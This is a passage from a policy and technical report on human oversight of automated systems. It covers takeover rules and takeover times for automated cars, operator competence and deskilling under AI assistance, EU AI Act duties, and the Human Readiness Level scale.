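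This change is understandable, because a driverless taxi has to deal with junctions, cyclists and double-parked vans, and no list of tests could cover them all. But the manufacturer now has to set many of the figures that Regulation 157 would have fixed for everyone, and the authority has to question those figures.

The user's duties depend on the feature. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's summary, explains that one category relies on a "fallback user", who must resume control on request, while the other does not. Before handing over control, the system must verify that the fallback user is ready. If nobody responds, the vehicle must enter a "mitigated risk condition", the new name for a safe state. The rules still address where a person is looking, since a drafting correction in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) refers to gaze directed at "the driving task relevant area".

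The rules for remote staff are less clear. A driverless taxi company may employ people in a control room who watch several cars, suggest a way around an obstacle or order a car to stop. The draft submitted for adoption referred to remote activities 19 times but defined only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. *Remote Support*, a proposal for the regulation's second version, proposes separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. Without them, a company and an authority could disagree about whether a person who approves a new route is assisting the car or controlling it, and therefore about how quickly that person has to respond.

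National law can fill some of the gap. DGITM (2024), a paper from the French transport ministry's transport directorate, describes an August 2022 decree that separates the operator who carries out a remote intervention from the supervisor who checks that operators follow the procedures. French rules also require an authorised person with a driving licence for the type of vehicle. However, a licence does not show that its holder can understand what is happening around a car they have just connected to from 30 kilometres away.

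WP.29's working party has also been drafting guidance on how to interpret the new rules and what evidence to provide. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the guidance for discussion in September 2026. For an applicant whose system relies on a fallback user, this guidance may matter as much as the regulation.

### How long drivers take to resume control

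Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Drivers took longer when using a handheld device, and less time when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the experiment.

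Many of the experiments behind the mean of under three seconds confronted drivers with an obstacle, and people respond quickly when they can see a reason to, so the mean may make ten seconds look more generous than it is. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median response took 4.6 seconds when drivers had no other task and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest responses took about 26 and 21 seconds respectively. Most takeover requests on a motorway should resemble this experiment more than those with a sudden obstacle, since the car has to deal with imminent collisions itself.

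The type of task also matters. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) analysed 51 experiments and found that non-driving tasks made takeovers worse, especially when they made the same demands on the driver as driving does. Reading a message, for example, occupies the eyes, unlike listening to the radio. The review found only weak evidence that shorter warnings impaired performance, and it found no effect from giving drivers extra information during the takeover.

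A driver can respond quickly to a takeover request and still drive badly. In *Take Over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided faster but generally drove worse, for instance by checking their mirrors less. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), a simulator study, Merat, Jamson and colleagues reported that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control to stabilise their position in the lane. A driver could therefore have her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road within four seconds and still be steering unsteadily half a minute later.

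Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where participants know that a takeover request will probably come soon and that nobody can get hurt. These conditions could affect the results in opposite directions. Participants may respond sooner than a commuter who has not had a request for three months, but a commuter who feels the car slowing down may take the request more seriously.

### Are ten seconds enough?

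Ten seconds is enough for the typical driver in these experiments, including one who has been reading, but the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's small sample needed more than twice as long. If ten seconds were the only protection, a regulator would have to ask what share of drivers need more, as in the tower calculation.

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 2% of drivers do not respond to a takeover request within ten seconds. Out of a million requests, 20,000 would go unanswered in time. If the automated system simply switched off, nobody would be driving those 20,000 moving cars. Under Regulation 157, the cars continue to drive themselves and then slow to a stop. Halving the share of slow drivers would help, but far less than making sure the automatic stop works.

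A car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a crash, particularly at night or just beyond a bend. This is a good reason for the requirement that faster cars must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, because they may then reach the hard shoulder. The regulation requires the car to stop in the least risky place it can reach in the circumstances, which may still be its current lane.

The automatic stop also does not protect against a driver who responds promptly but badly. If she takes the wheel and looks at the road after four seconds, the system may switch off without starting the stop. Merat and colleagues' results suggest she may not yet have steady control. Regulation 157 has a check for attention but none for how well she drives in the next half minute. A longer minimum wait would not solve this, because the problem occurs when she takes over early.

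One possible remedy is to test the quality of the takeover as well as its timing. For example, a criterion could require that drivers who have been reading stay in their lane and keep a safe distance for 40 seconds after the system switches off, in a stated share of trials. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, already classifies hazardous situations by how likely drivers are to control them. The manufacturer could also delay the switch-off until the driver's steering has matched the car's for a few seconds, although this might hinder a driver who needs to swerve.

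In a severe failure, the driver may not get even the ten seconds, because the car may begin to stop immediately. The car may also no longer meet the regulation's other requirements. The manufacturer must declare which failures could have these effects, and the authority should examine that list especially closely, because the driver and the automatic stop are both least reliable then.

### What other sectors can borrow

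Several parts of these rules would suit a control tower or a hospital. A monitoring system could require two different signs that the operator is available, each within a fixed time. Requests to the operator could become more insistent on a schedule. The system could suspend her other tasks when she is needed, and keep control until it has evidence that she is touching the controls and looking at the right thing. These are all requirements on equipment, so a laboratory can test them repeatedly without recruiting a representative sample of operators.

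Using these indicators outside driving would require new evidence. A driver who looks at the road is at least looking in the right place, but a tower controller may need to look at the runway, a radar display or a list of flights within the same ten seconds. A radiologist looks at the scan whether she is examining it carefully or about to accept whatever the AI suggests, so gaze would be a poor measure of her attention. Her decisions on scans with known errors would be a better one.

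The takeover times are even less transferable. Ten seconds is tolerable in a car because the car can keep driving for that long and then stop. This arrangement could work for the runway-crossing assistant only when aircraft have not yet reached the runway. An airliner in flight cannot stop, so its automation would have to keep flying until a pilot responded, or land by itself.

A drug pump can always stop, but stopping may be the wrong response. A few minutes' interruption might do little harm to a patient receiving antibiotics but could kill one who depends on a drug to maintain blood pressure. The manufacturer of an AI-controlled pump would need a different safe state for each type of drug, perhaps a fixed dose that a doctor sets beforehand.

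If the system has no safe state to fall back on, the operator is the last protection, and a minimum wait copied from Regulation 157 would be meaningless. The criterion has to specify what share of operators, including slow ones, must take over successfully in the time available, and how well they must perform afterwards.

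## Specifying the operator's competence, authority and retained skill

The result of a takeover test depends on which operator is tested, so the applicant has to describe the operator as precisely as the equipment, in terms an assessor can compare with the people who do the work.

The table does this for the runway-crossing assistant, with invented figures.

| What to specify | Example | Evidence an assessor can ask for |
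|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system's limits | She knows in which light and traffic the assistant makes most of its mistakes | Her answers about recorded cases, some of which the assistant got wrong |
| Practised intervention | She has cancelled ten wrong permissions in the simulator in the last six months | Timed simulator records, including failed attempts |
| Authority to refuse or stop | She may switch the assistant off without asking a manager | The written instruction, the log of past stops, and interviews about what followed them |
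| Fitness | She has a valid medical certificate and works at most two hours without a break | Certificates, and rosters as worked, not as planned |
| Staffing | A second qualified controller can take over a position within two minutes | Rosters for nights, holidays and sick leave |
| Number of systems supervised | One airport and at most six moving aircraft | Traffic logs showing how often the numbers exceeded the limit |

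Of competence, authority and retained skill, authority is the easiest to claim without evidence. The EDPS defines an operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system, and counts the belief that operators have this authority among the common flawed assumptions about oversight. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart does not show what happens to a controller who stops the assistant at the busiest hour. A log with no stops is also ambiguous, because the assistant may be excellent or the controllers may not dare to stop it. The assessor can tell which is true by checking how many known mistakes the assistant made in the same period.

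Fitness changes during a shift, so a medical certificate is only part of the evidence. US rules generally limit reactor operators to 16 working hours in any 24 hours and 72 in any seven days, and inspectors can check compliance against time sheets. EU air traffic controllers must stop working and tell their employer if they doubt they can do the job safely, but this duty is useful only if the tower has somebody to replace them.

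### How many systems can one person supervise?

Some rules fix how many machines one person may operate or how many operators must be on shift. The FAA's Part 107 lets a remote pilot fly only one small drone at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. US rules require a conventional nuclear plant with one operating reactor to have at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. Compliance with such numbers is easy to check, but they suit only the kind of work they were written for.

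For a new system, the applicant can start with how often the system needs help and for how long. Suppose each of ten driverless taxis needs help once an hour on average, and each request takes three minutes. For any one car, the other nine occupy the operator for 27 minutes of every hour, so about 45% of its requests arrive while she is busy. If at least 95% of requests must be answered immediately, she can supervise only two cars.

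Far fewer requests have to wait if the control room staff share the cars. Five people looking after 50 taxis still have ten each, but if requests arrive at random and go to whoever is free, by standard queueing theory only about 13% have to wait. The disadvantage is that the person who answers may know nothing about what the car has been doing. A specification of "ten cars per operator" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the number of people on duty and how they divide the requests. The assessor can ask for the recorded waiting times, especially from the busiest hour.

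### What the AI Act requires of employers

Article 26(2) of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 26*) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The managers in Polish job centres who forbade overrides would have had trouble meeting this requirement. But the article sets no level of competence and requires no examination, so two companies could give their staff very different training and both claim to comply.

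The next paragraph, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider indicated. The Act therefore sets no minimum staffing and no limit on how many systems one person supervises.

The provider can make the duty more precise in the instructions for use, because deployers must take measures to follow them. In *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), VDE expected the European standard to cover competency requirements for the deployer's staff in those instructions. Oversight was still in Part 1 of the draft standard at the time. If the instructions for a recruitment tool required reviewers to catch 18 of 20 planted errors before they started, an inspector could ask to see the scores.

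Article 4, on AI literacy, is weaker, though it also covers AI systems that are not high-risk. It has applied since February 2025, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The original wording required companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy only "to their best extent", as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now requires them only to take measures to support that level of literacy, considering people's knowledge, experience and training and the context in which they will use the system.

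According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), in practice this means documenting training and awareness programmes, not certifying individual competence. The Act's definition of AI literacy covers informed deployment and awareness of risks and opportunities but does not mention intervening, so a nurse could be AI-literate without ever having practised stopping the pump.

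Neither article requires evidence that an operator can do the job. Article 26(2) comes closer, but, like most of the Act, it does not apply directly to aircraft, cars or machinery.

### Two people checking one match

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, Article 14(5) requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to check a match separately. An exception, set out in full in AESIA's guide, covers policing, border control, migration and asylum where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. The exception could therefore remove the second reviewer from cases in which a false match leads to an arrest.

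The benefit of a second reviewer depends on the word "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both accept only 1%. If the second reviewer can see the first one's decision and simply copies it half the time, the figure rises to 5.5%:

0.10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.055

Putting two reviewers on separate screens does not make their errors independent. The system proposed the match because the two faces look alike, and that resemblance may fool both reviewers. A better test would give both reviewers the same known false matches and count how often neither objects.

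DIN's published contents list for prEN 18229-3 includes clauses on "manual reviewer independence mechanisms" and "manual reviewer competency requirements". According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A supplier can build software that hides the first reviewer's answer, but the employer chooses the reviewers and decides how many matches they must check per hour.

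### Licences compared with employer training

Some sectors examine operators one at a time. The table shows three, with the recurring checks that follow the first licence.

| Operators | Recurring check | Recent practice required | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, EU | Proficiency check every year for the aircraft type, and an airline check every six months | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days to carry passengers | The regulation, for example heading generally within 5° with all engines running |
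| Air traffic controllers, EU | Assessment at least every three years for the unit where they work | No break of more than 90 days, and a minimum number of hours | Mostly the unit's own scheme, which the authority approves |
| Reactor operators, US | Operating test every year and a written examination every two years | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | The regulator's examination standards |

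The pilots' check comes closest of the three to a full criterion. It specifies the person, the manoeuvre, the measure and the tolerance, and it includes a hand-flown approach with one engine simulated as failed, but it does not test whether a pilot notices a bad suggestion from an AI.

The rules on recent practice have a different weakness. They are based on counts of hours, shifts or landings, and on the assumption that people at work are using their skills. A controller could work full time with the crossing assistant for a year and meet every such requirement without ever deciding on a crossing herself.

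Remote operators have no settled equivalent. STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, applies to people serving on board, so training requirements for a person steering a ship from shore depend on national law. France requires an authorisation and a driving licence for remote intervention in vehicles. A doctor's general licence to practise does not certify them on a particular AI tool, and each hospital decides what training doctors need before they use one.

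An independent examiner has less reason than an employer to pass someone because of a staff shortage. But licensing is slow and expensive, and requiring it of everyone who reviews a recruitment tool's output would be excessive. It would be cheaper for the provider to design the test, the employer to run it, and the authority to examine a sample of the recordings.

### When a maker assumes training that nobody must provide

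In principle, the maker states what the operator must know and be able to do, the deployer provides the people and the time, and the licensing authority, if there is one, checks the individual operator. The maker's safety assessment depends on the other two doing their part, but the maker may not have the power to make them do it.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that licences alone do not prevent this problem. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a wrong activation of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, and apply an existing procedure. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS, and pilots who already flew the older 737 needed no simulator session on it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's assessment had not adequately considered how simultaneous alerts would affect the crew's response. MCAS was conventional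 software, but the same mistake is possible with any system whose safety depends on a quick and correct human response.

A patient at home has even less protection. AESIA gives the example of an AI insulin pump that proposes a wrong dose because of a faulty measurement, and no doctor checks the dose before the patient takes it. If the maker's assessment assumes a trained user, someone has to train the patient. But the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the deployer's duties, and Article 4 is mainly about staff. If no hospital or clinic is responsible for the pump's use, the Act doesn't require any employer to train the patient. The maker then has to design a pump that is safe for an untrained person or arrange the training itself.

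An assessor can look for such gaps by listing every assumption about the operator in the safety assessment, then asking who must make it true and where this is recorded. If the supplier assumes that controllers practise cancelling permissions twice a year, the assessor should list the tower's training manager and the clause that requires her to provide the sessions. If there is no such person or clause, the supplier should not count on the practice when calculating the risk.

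### Does working with AI erode skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Zhou (2025) reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

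The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed, that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that there were too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

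The fall is harder to dismiss because men made up a larger share of the second group. Doctors find more adenomas in men, so that change should have raised the detection rate. After adjustment for such factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss and treats the result as an early signal.

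A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is a rougher measure than adenoma detection because it needs no laboratory analysis. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's before-and-after difference was statistically significant.

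This weakens the case for rapid skill loss but does not refute it. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish centres kept switching between examinations with and without it.

Learning with AI could improve later performance. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better later results from doctors who trained with AI, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

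Skills may also fade at different rates. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, but they had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Tests for the crossing assistant should therefore check whether a controller can still work out which aircraft are in conflict, as well as whether she can still say the right words to a pilot.

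### A criterion for retained skill

The Decoder reports that experts responded to the Polish study by calling for performance monitoring, training and regular practice without AI. An organisation could do all three and still have operators whose skill had fallen too far. A criterion needs at least a baseline, a test without AI, a testing interval and a limit on how much skill the operator may lose.

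The baseline is a measurement taken before the operator starts using the AI. Without it, a poor result two years later could mean that the operator has lost skill or never had it. The criterion also needs a minimum standard, because an operator can stay close to a baseline that was already poor. One experienced doctor in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 11.6% of examinations before AI and 9.4% after, a small change from a very low starting point, though the doctor's patients may explain the low rate. For an operator who has never worked without AI, the minimum is the only standard available at first.

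Employers should retest operators before they could lose more skill than the criterion allows. If the limit is six percentage points and skill falls by two points a month, they need to test at least every three months. Nobody knows how fast skill really falls in most jobs. Since the decline in Poland appeared within three months, an employer could start with that interval and lengthen it if the results stay stable.

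Ordinary work rarely provides enough data for the unaided test, in which the operator works without the AI. A hospital would need about 820 examinations by the same doctor in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, whereas the Norwegian trial aimed for 100. Doctors working without AI may also miss more adenomas. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Testing doctors on recorded cases with known answers avoids both problems, but it cannot test how well they handle the instrument.

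A tower can run the test in its simulator. The criterion might require each controller to judge 200 crossings, half of them unsafe, with the assistant switched off (the numbers here are invented). She would take the test before first using the assistant and every three months afterwards, with different cases each time. To pass, she would have to identify at least 95 of the unsafe crossings and wrongly reject at most five safe ones. In later tests, she would also have to identify no more than four fewer unsafe crossings than she did in her first. A controller who failed would not supervise the assistant alone until she had practised and passed.

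## Rating a system's readiness for human use

The Human Readiness Level (HRL) scale in the HFES standard ANSI/HFES 400-2021 rates how far developers have gone in designing and testing a system for the people who will use it. Even a controller who passes every skill test can struggle with a display that its developers never tested with controllers.

A level is a rating of maturity. It neither certifies the system nor measures an individual operator.

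### Why the scale has nine levels

The Human Readiness Level scale copies the nine Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs). According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), NASA created the TRL scale in the 1970s and formalised it in 1989. A technology at level 1 is a basic idea, and one at level 9 has worked in real use. Managers use TRLs to decide which technologies to buy, but the levels don't measure how well people can use a technology. A radio can reach level 9 even if its users often press the wrong button.

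Both scales have nine levels, so a manager can compare the two numbers directly. Judi See, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, led the writing of the standard. In Sandia's example, level 4 means that engineers check that a component works in the laboratory, and human factors specialists do comparable laboratory work on how people might use it. See (2020) describes the aim as a shift from lagging indicators, the errors people make once a system is in service, to evidence of usability collected beforehand.

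The committee could instead have added questions about users to the technology scale. In *Systematic Approach to Assessing the Readiness of a Technology*, Austrian, Sawyer and colleagues report that experts interviewed at Sandia preferred this option to a separate scale. A combined score would be simpler to report, but it could not show that the engineering was nearly finished while the work on users had barely begun.

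### What each level requires

*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) sets the two scales side by side. The table gives both in plainer words.

| Level | What the developers have done for the users | What the engineers have done with the technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identified the human abilities, limits and behaviour that matter | Observed the basic principles |
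| 2 | Worked out how people might use it and which design guidelines apply | Formulated a concept or use |
| 3 | Set requirements for how people must perform and interact with it | Shown that the critical functions are feasible |
| 4 | Compared design options using models and tests of single tasks | Made the components work in a laboratory |
| 5 | Tried out prototypes with representative users in simulations of parts of the job | Made the components work in realistic conditions |
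| 6 | Demonstrated a mature design in a realistic simulation or a real setting | Demonstrated a model or prototype in realistic conditions |
| 7 | Verified the design with representative users, the system's own hardware and software, and the real workplace | Demonstrated a prototype in the real workplace |
| 8 | Tested the completed system with representative users doing real work, and had it approved | Completed the system and qualified it by testing |
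| 9 | Monitored how people and system perform together across the full range of use | Proved the system in real operations |

To move a system up a level, human factors specialists answer a set of questions and check the supporting evidence against exit criteria, as Steelman and Handley explain in *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*. One level 1 question, which See quotes in *HRL Scale History and Utility*, is whether the developers have identified the key characteristics of potential users. For the crossing assistant, the evidence might be interviews with controllers at several airports. The version of the scale that See quotes had 74 yes/no questions, and Austrian and colleagues extracted 100 from the published standard.

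In an amendment open for comment until January 2024, HFES accepts students, members of the design team or retired operators as test participants in the early phases. From level 5, participants must be representative users, whom HFES defines in a draft of the standard as people with the range of characteristics that matter in the target population. They need not be the people who will eventually use the system. For the tower, a representative group would include newly qualified controllers as well as the veterans who tend to volunteer for trials.

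The tasks become realistic more gradually. At levels 4 and 5, participants do parts of the job, not necessarily together or in the usual order. At level 6, they work through a full range of scenarios with a realistic prototype. Level 7 uses the final hardware and software, and level 8 requires the completed system in real operations.

Most of these steps only require that certain work be done. A specialist can establish that a trial took place with representative participants, but the scale sets no common pass mark for their performance. The pass marks have to come from the requirements that developers set at level 3. A requirement that controllers stop 99% of wrong permissions in time gives verification at level 7 a definite meaning, but if the requirement is that the display should be "easy to use", a system could reach level 7 with hardly any evidence of human control. The US Army equipment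 described by Johns Hopkins APL also had a gap at level 3, because nobody had set requirements for carrying it by hand.

Published versions of the scale also differ at level 8. Austrian and colleagues print a version in which the developers validate "total human-system performance", while Stroeve and colleagues refer to verifying the "human systems design". The first standard is harder to meet, because a design can satisfy every written requirement and still not help people do the job. A buyer who specifies a level in a contract should therefore include its wording.

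### Technology level 7, human level 4

Suppose the crossing assistant has reached technology level 7 but only human level 4. A prototype at a working airport reads the cameras and produces permissions in live traffic, but nobody sends them to the pilots. The engineers have shown that the equipment works in a real tower with real data.

A high technology readiness level is weaker evidence of readiness for an AI than for a radio. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that a model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

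On the human side, the developers have compared a few display layouts and tested parts of the controller's task. The prediction that 27% of interventions will come too late is therefore still a calculation from steps timed separately, possibly with students. No licensed controller has yet done all five steps in a row while another pilot was calling. Nor has anyone shown that controllers would notice a wrong permission in ordinary traffic or could manage if the assistant failed in an emergency.

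Because of this gap, a design that the engineers regard as nearly finished may still have to change to meet users' needs. If trials at level 5 show that controllers need each permission earlier, the engineers will have to change the assistant and repeat some of the tests that earned it level 7. The programme manager should pay for the trials at levels 5 and 6 before ordering the final version, and keep the prototype from sending permissions until then.

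The levels are ranks, and the steps between them can take different amounts of time. Moving from 4 to 5 might take a month and moving from 5 to 6 a year, so the size of the gap can't be used to predict how long closing it will take. Averaging the two scores to 5.5 would be meaningless for the same reason. Stroeve and colleagues note that the risk also depends on the phase of the project. A three-level gap matters less at the start, when the design can be changed by editing a drawing.

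The Department of Defense says a system's human readiness level should keep pace with its technology readiness level. Austrian and colleagues assume that equal progress is not always appropriate, and they list software projects in which human readiness was ahead. Human readiness can only get so far ahead, because nobody can complete human readiness level 7 without the system's hardware and software. They also list a robot for maintenance inspections and the Army's artillery command software as cases in which the technology was ahead.

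### What changes for AI

*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) keeps the nine levels but gives each one two exit criteria, one for the model and its data and one for the people who use it. A system must meet both to advance. The paper's example is a machine-learning model that uses written failure records to rank maintenance jobs by urgency. Engineers, technicians and managers would otherwise each interpret these records differently. The table shows five of the levels.

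| Level | Model and data | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the maintenance records the model needs | Study the staff's roles and how they interpret the records |
| 3 | Choose candidate models and plan experiments to compare them | Decide how to tell staff that a job is urgent |
| 5 | Compare the model's output with experts' judgements | Have staff rank jobs with a prototype in simulated scenarios |
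| 7 | Measure accuracy and false alarms on live records | Have staff use the final system in routine and emergency work |
| 9 | Monitor performance and audit the rankings for bias | Review privacy, fairness and transparency |

The example illustrates how to apply the scale but does not report a trial. It does not specify how accurate the model must be or how many staff must rank the jobs correctly. Because the model is supposed to reduce the subjectivity of human judgement, the level 5 check of its agreement with experts is convincing only if the experts agree with each other.

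Yalim and Handley move monitoring earlier, to level 8, which requires arrangements for detecting a decline in the model's performance and retraining the model. They also want specialists to revisit the levels after every significant update, using records of how usable and explainable each version of the model is.

It makes sense to include the model in the human scale, because a controller cannot work safely with an assistant that is often wrong. But including it makes the comparison with the technology scale less informative. A system stuck at human level 4 might have a good model and a poor display, or the reverse, and these problems need different specialists. A developer who adopts the two criteria should report the result for each separately.

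### What adoption requires of US defence programmes

The Department of Defense announced on 1 August 2025 that it had adopted the standard. In the announcement, it explained why human readiness matters but set no minimum level, deadline or penalty for programmes that fall behind. At a 2026 conference covered by Marjorie Censer for the magazine Aerospace America, Judi See predicted that contractors would follow the department because the scale would appear in their contracts.

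Congress had already acted, but accounts differ on what it required. According to HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025), the defence authorisation act for 2025 required the Department of Defense to consider using the standard in its procedures and to report the human readiness level of every major development and acquisition programme. GTRI (2025), a research institute at Georgia Tech, describes the act as mandating the levels in all "programs of record".

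HFES's narrower reading seems more likely to be right, since the society had campaigned for the provision for years and had little reason to understate it. Under that reading, the department must disclose that a programme has a human readiness level of 4, but the programme may continue. Disclosure can still be useful, because a general who sees a technology readiness level of 7 beside a human readiness level of 4 may ask questions that a 200-page test report would not have prompted.

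### The study for US air traffic systems

The FAA paid for the study by Austrian and colleagues, which examined whether the scale could fit into the agency's process for buying air traffic systems. This process is separate from its process for certifying aircraft. The researchers compared the standard's 100 questions with 45 of the agency's acquisition documents, most of them templates, and found a place for 91 of the answers.

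Six of the other nine questions concern habitability and survivability, which the researchers considered irrelevant to air traffic systems. The last three concern systems already in use. One is whether the developers have updated their analysis of users' tasks with the production system in real operations, and the other two are whether anyone evaluates how later upgrades or mission changes affect people. The researchers argue that other FAA procedures cover these matters. For AI, these last three are among the most important questions on the list, so a buyer should check that someone is responsible for answering them.

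The 91 matches show that the FAA could apply the scale without creating a new process. Past projects may still have filled in the templates poorly, or produced systems that were not ready for controllers.

### The NLR framework

In the assessment framework by Stroeve and colleagues, a team uses both scales to decide what to assess and when. The team first determines the system's level of automation and its technology and human readiness levels. It then chooses from ten performance areas, including safety, human factors, security and liability, identifies which of the authority's certification objectives apply at this stage, and lists the others for later.

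Next, the team agrees on criteria for acceptable performance, describes the system and its users, and lists everything that could vary, from normal reaction times to sensor failures. It uses this list to build critical scenarios, such as two aircraft converging on one route, and rates each performance area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. If the results are too uncertain, the team improves its methods and repeats the assessment. The team moves the design towards the next level if the results are good and revises it at the same level if they are poor.

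The framework improves on the scale alone by requiring the team to agree on criteria before it sees the results. The levels also determine how detailed each assessment should be. An early assessment might roughly cover the whole airport, while a later one might examine how a controller and the AI interact in a few scenarios.

Stroeve and colleagues tried the framework on the HAIKU project's tower assistant, which was at technology level 5 to 6. They describe their insights as qualitative. They exclude generative AI and systems that keep adapting. A trial with a system close to approval would be a harder test.

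They associate approval by a certifying authority mainly with level 8 but recommend involving the regulator earlier. Level 8 uses the word "approved", but the approval a system needs depends on its use. An army can approve a system for its own missions, while the supplier of a tower assistant would still need whatever approval aviation law requires. The rating alone would not support the supplier's application, but the trial records from levels 7 and 8 could if the authority accepts how the supplier collected them.

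### How much weight can a level bear?

The standard specifies what evidence developers need but not how to produce it. *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* (Handley, 2025) observes that the standard relies on an organisation's existing policies and that many organisations have no formal process for this work. To address this, the paper matches suitable data to each readiness level.

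Leaving the method open is defensible because a helmet display and a cockpit need different tests. HFES's *Proposed Standard* on testing people and AI together may eventually provide some of the missing guidance. Until then, a company without human factors specialists could answer all the questions with little evidence to support its answers.

Scoring also depends on judgement. The standard is meant for qualified experts, who decide which questions apply, but Austrian and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that its users may vary widely in knowledge. The researchers had good reason to drop the questions on survivability, but a supplier that is behind schedule could drop the questions on fatigue and still claim level 6. Requiring a written reason for every omitted question and a second assessor from outside the project would make this harder.

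A single number can also hide which part of a system is weak. Suppose the crossing assistant's display and training meet level 6 but its alarms only meet level 4. A strict assessor would rate the whole system at 4 because of the alarms, but a manager who sees only that score might spend her budget on the display. Sandia argues for a single number because people in any industry can understand it. That is true of the overall score, but it doesn't justify leaving out the details behind it.

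Browne and Bailey would replace the single score for military AI with five gates: alignment with the commander's intent, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. A system would need to meet a minimum standard in each, so excellent data could not compensate for poor usability. However, their "human readiness" includes whether operators have had training and trust the system, so it mixes the state of the product with the state of its users, and a certifier would have to separate the two.

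AI also makes a level go out of date faster. Suppose the supplier reaches level 7 with one version of the assistant, then retrains the model. The new version makes fewer mistakes overall, but more of them at midday, when controllers have learned to expect few. The level 7 rating applies only to the version that was tested. Austrian and colleagues accept that levels can fall as well as rise, and Yalim and Handley propose reassessing after significant updates. They admit that deciding which updates are significant is subjective, especially for a system that learns continuously. At a minimum, every level should be reported with the software version and the date of the trials.

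The most serious gap is in the evidence that the scale works. In publications up to 2022, Austrian and colleagues found 14 case studies, all of which applied the levels to past projects. They found no organisation that had used the scale from the start of a large acquisition programme. Researchers who look back at a troubled project already know what went wrong, so they can easily see which question would have caught it. Yalim and Handley also acknowledge that nobody has shown how much the scale reduces human error or cost.

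Supporters can reasonably reply that the activities behind the levels, such as testing with real users before production, are good practice whatever level a system receives. That is a reason to do the testing, but it does not show that operators make fewer mistakes with a system at level 8 than with one at level 6. To find out, someone would have to record the levels of many systems before they enter service and then count the errors people make with them.

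## Testing operators and AI together

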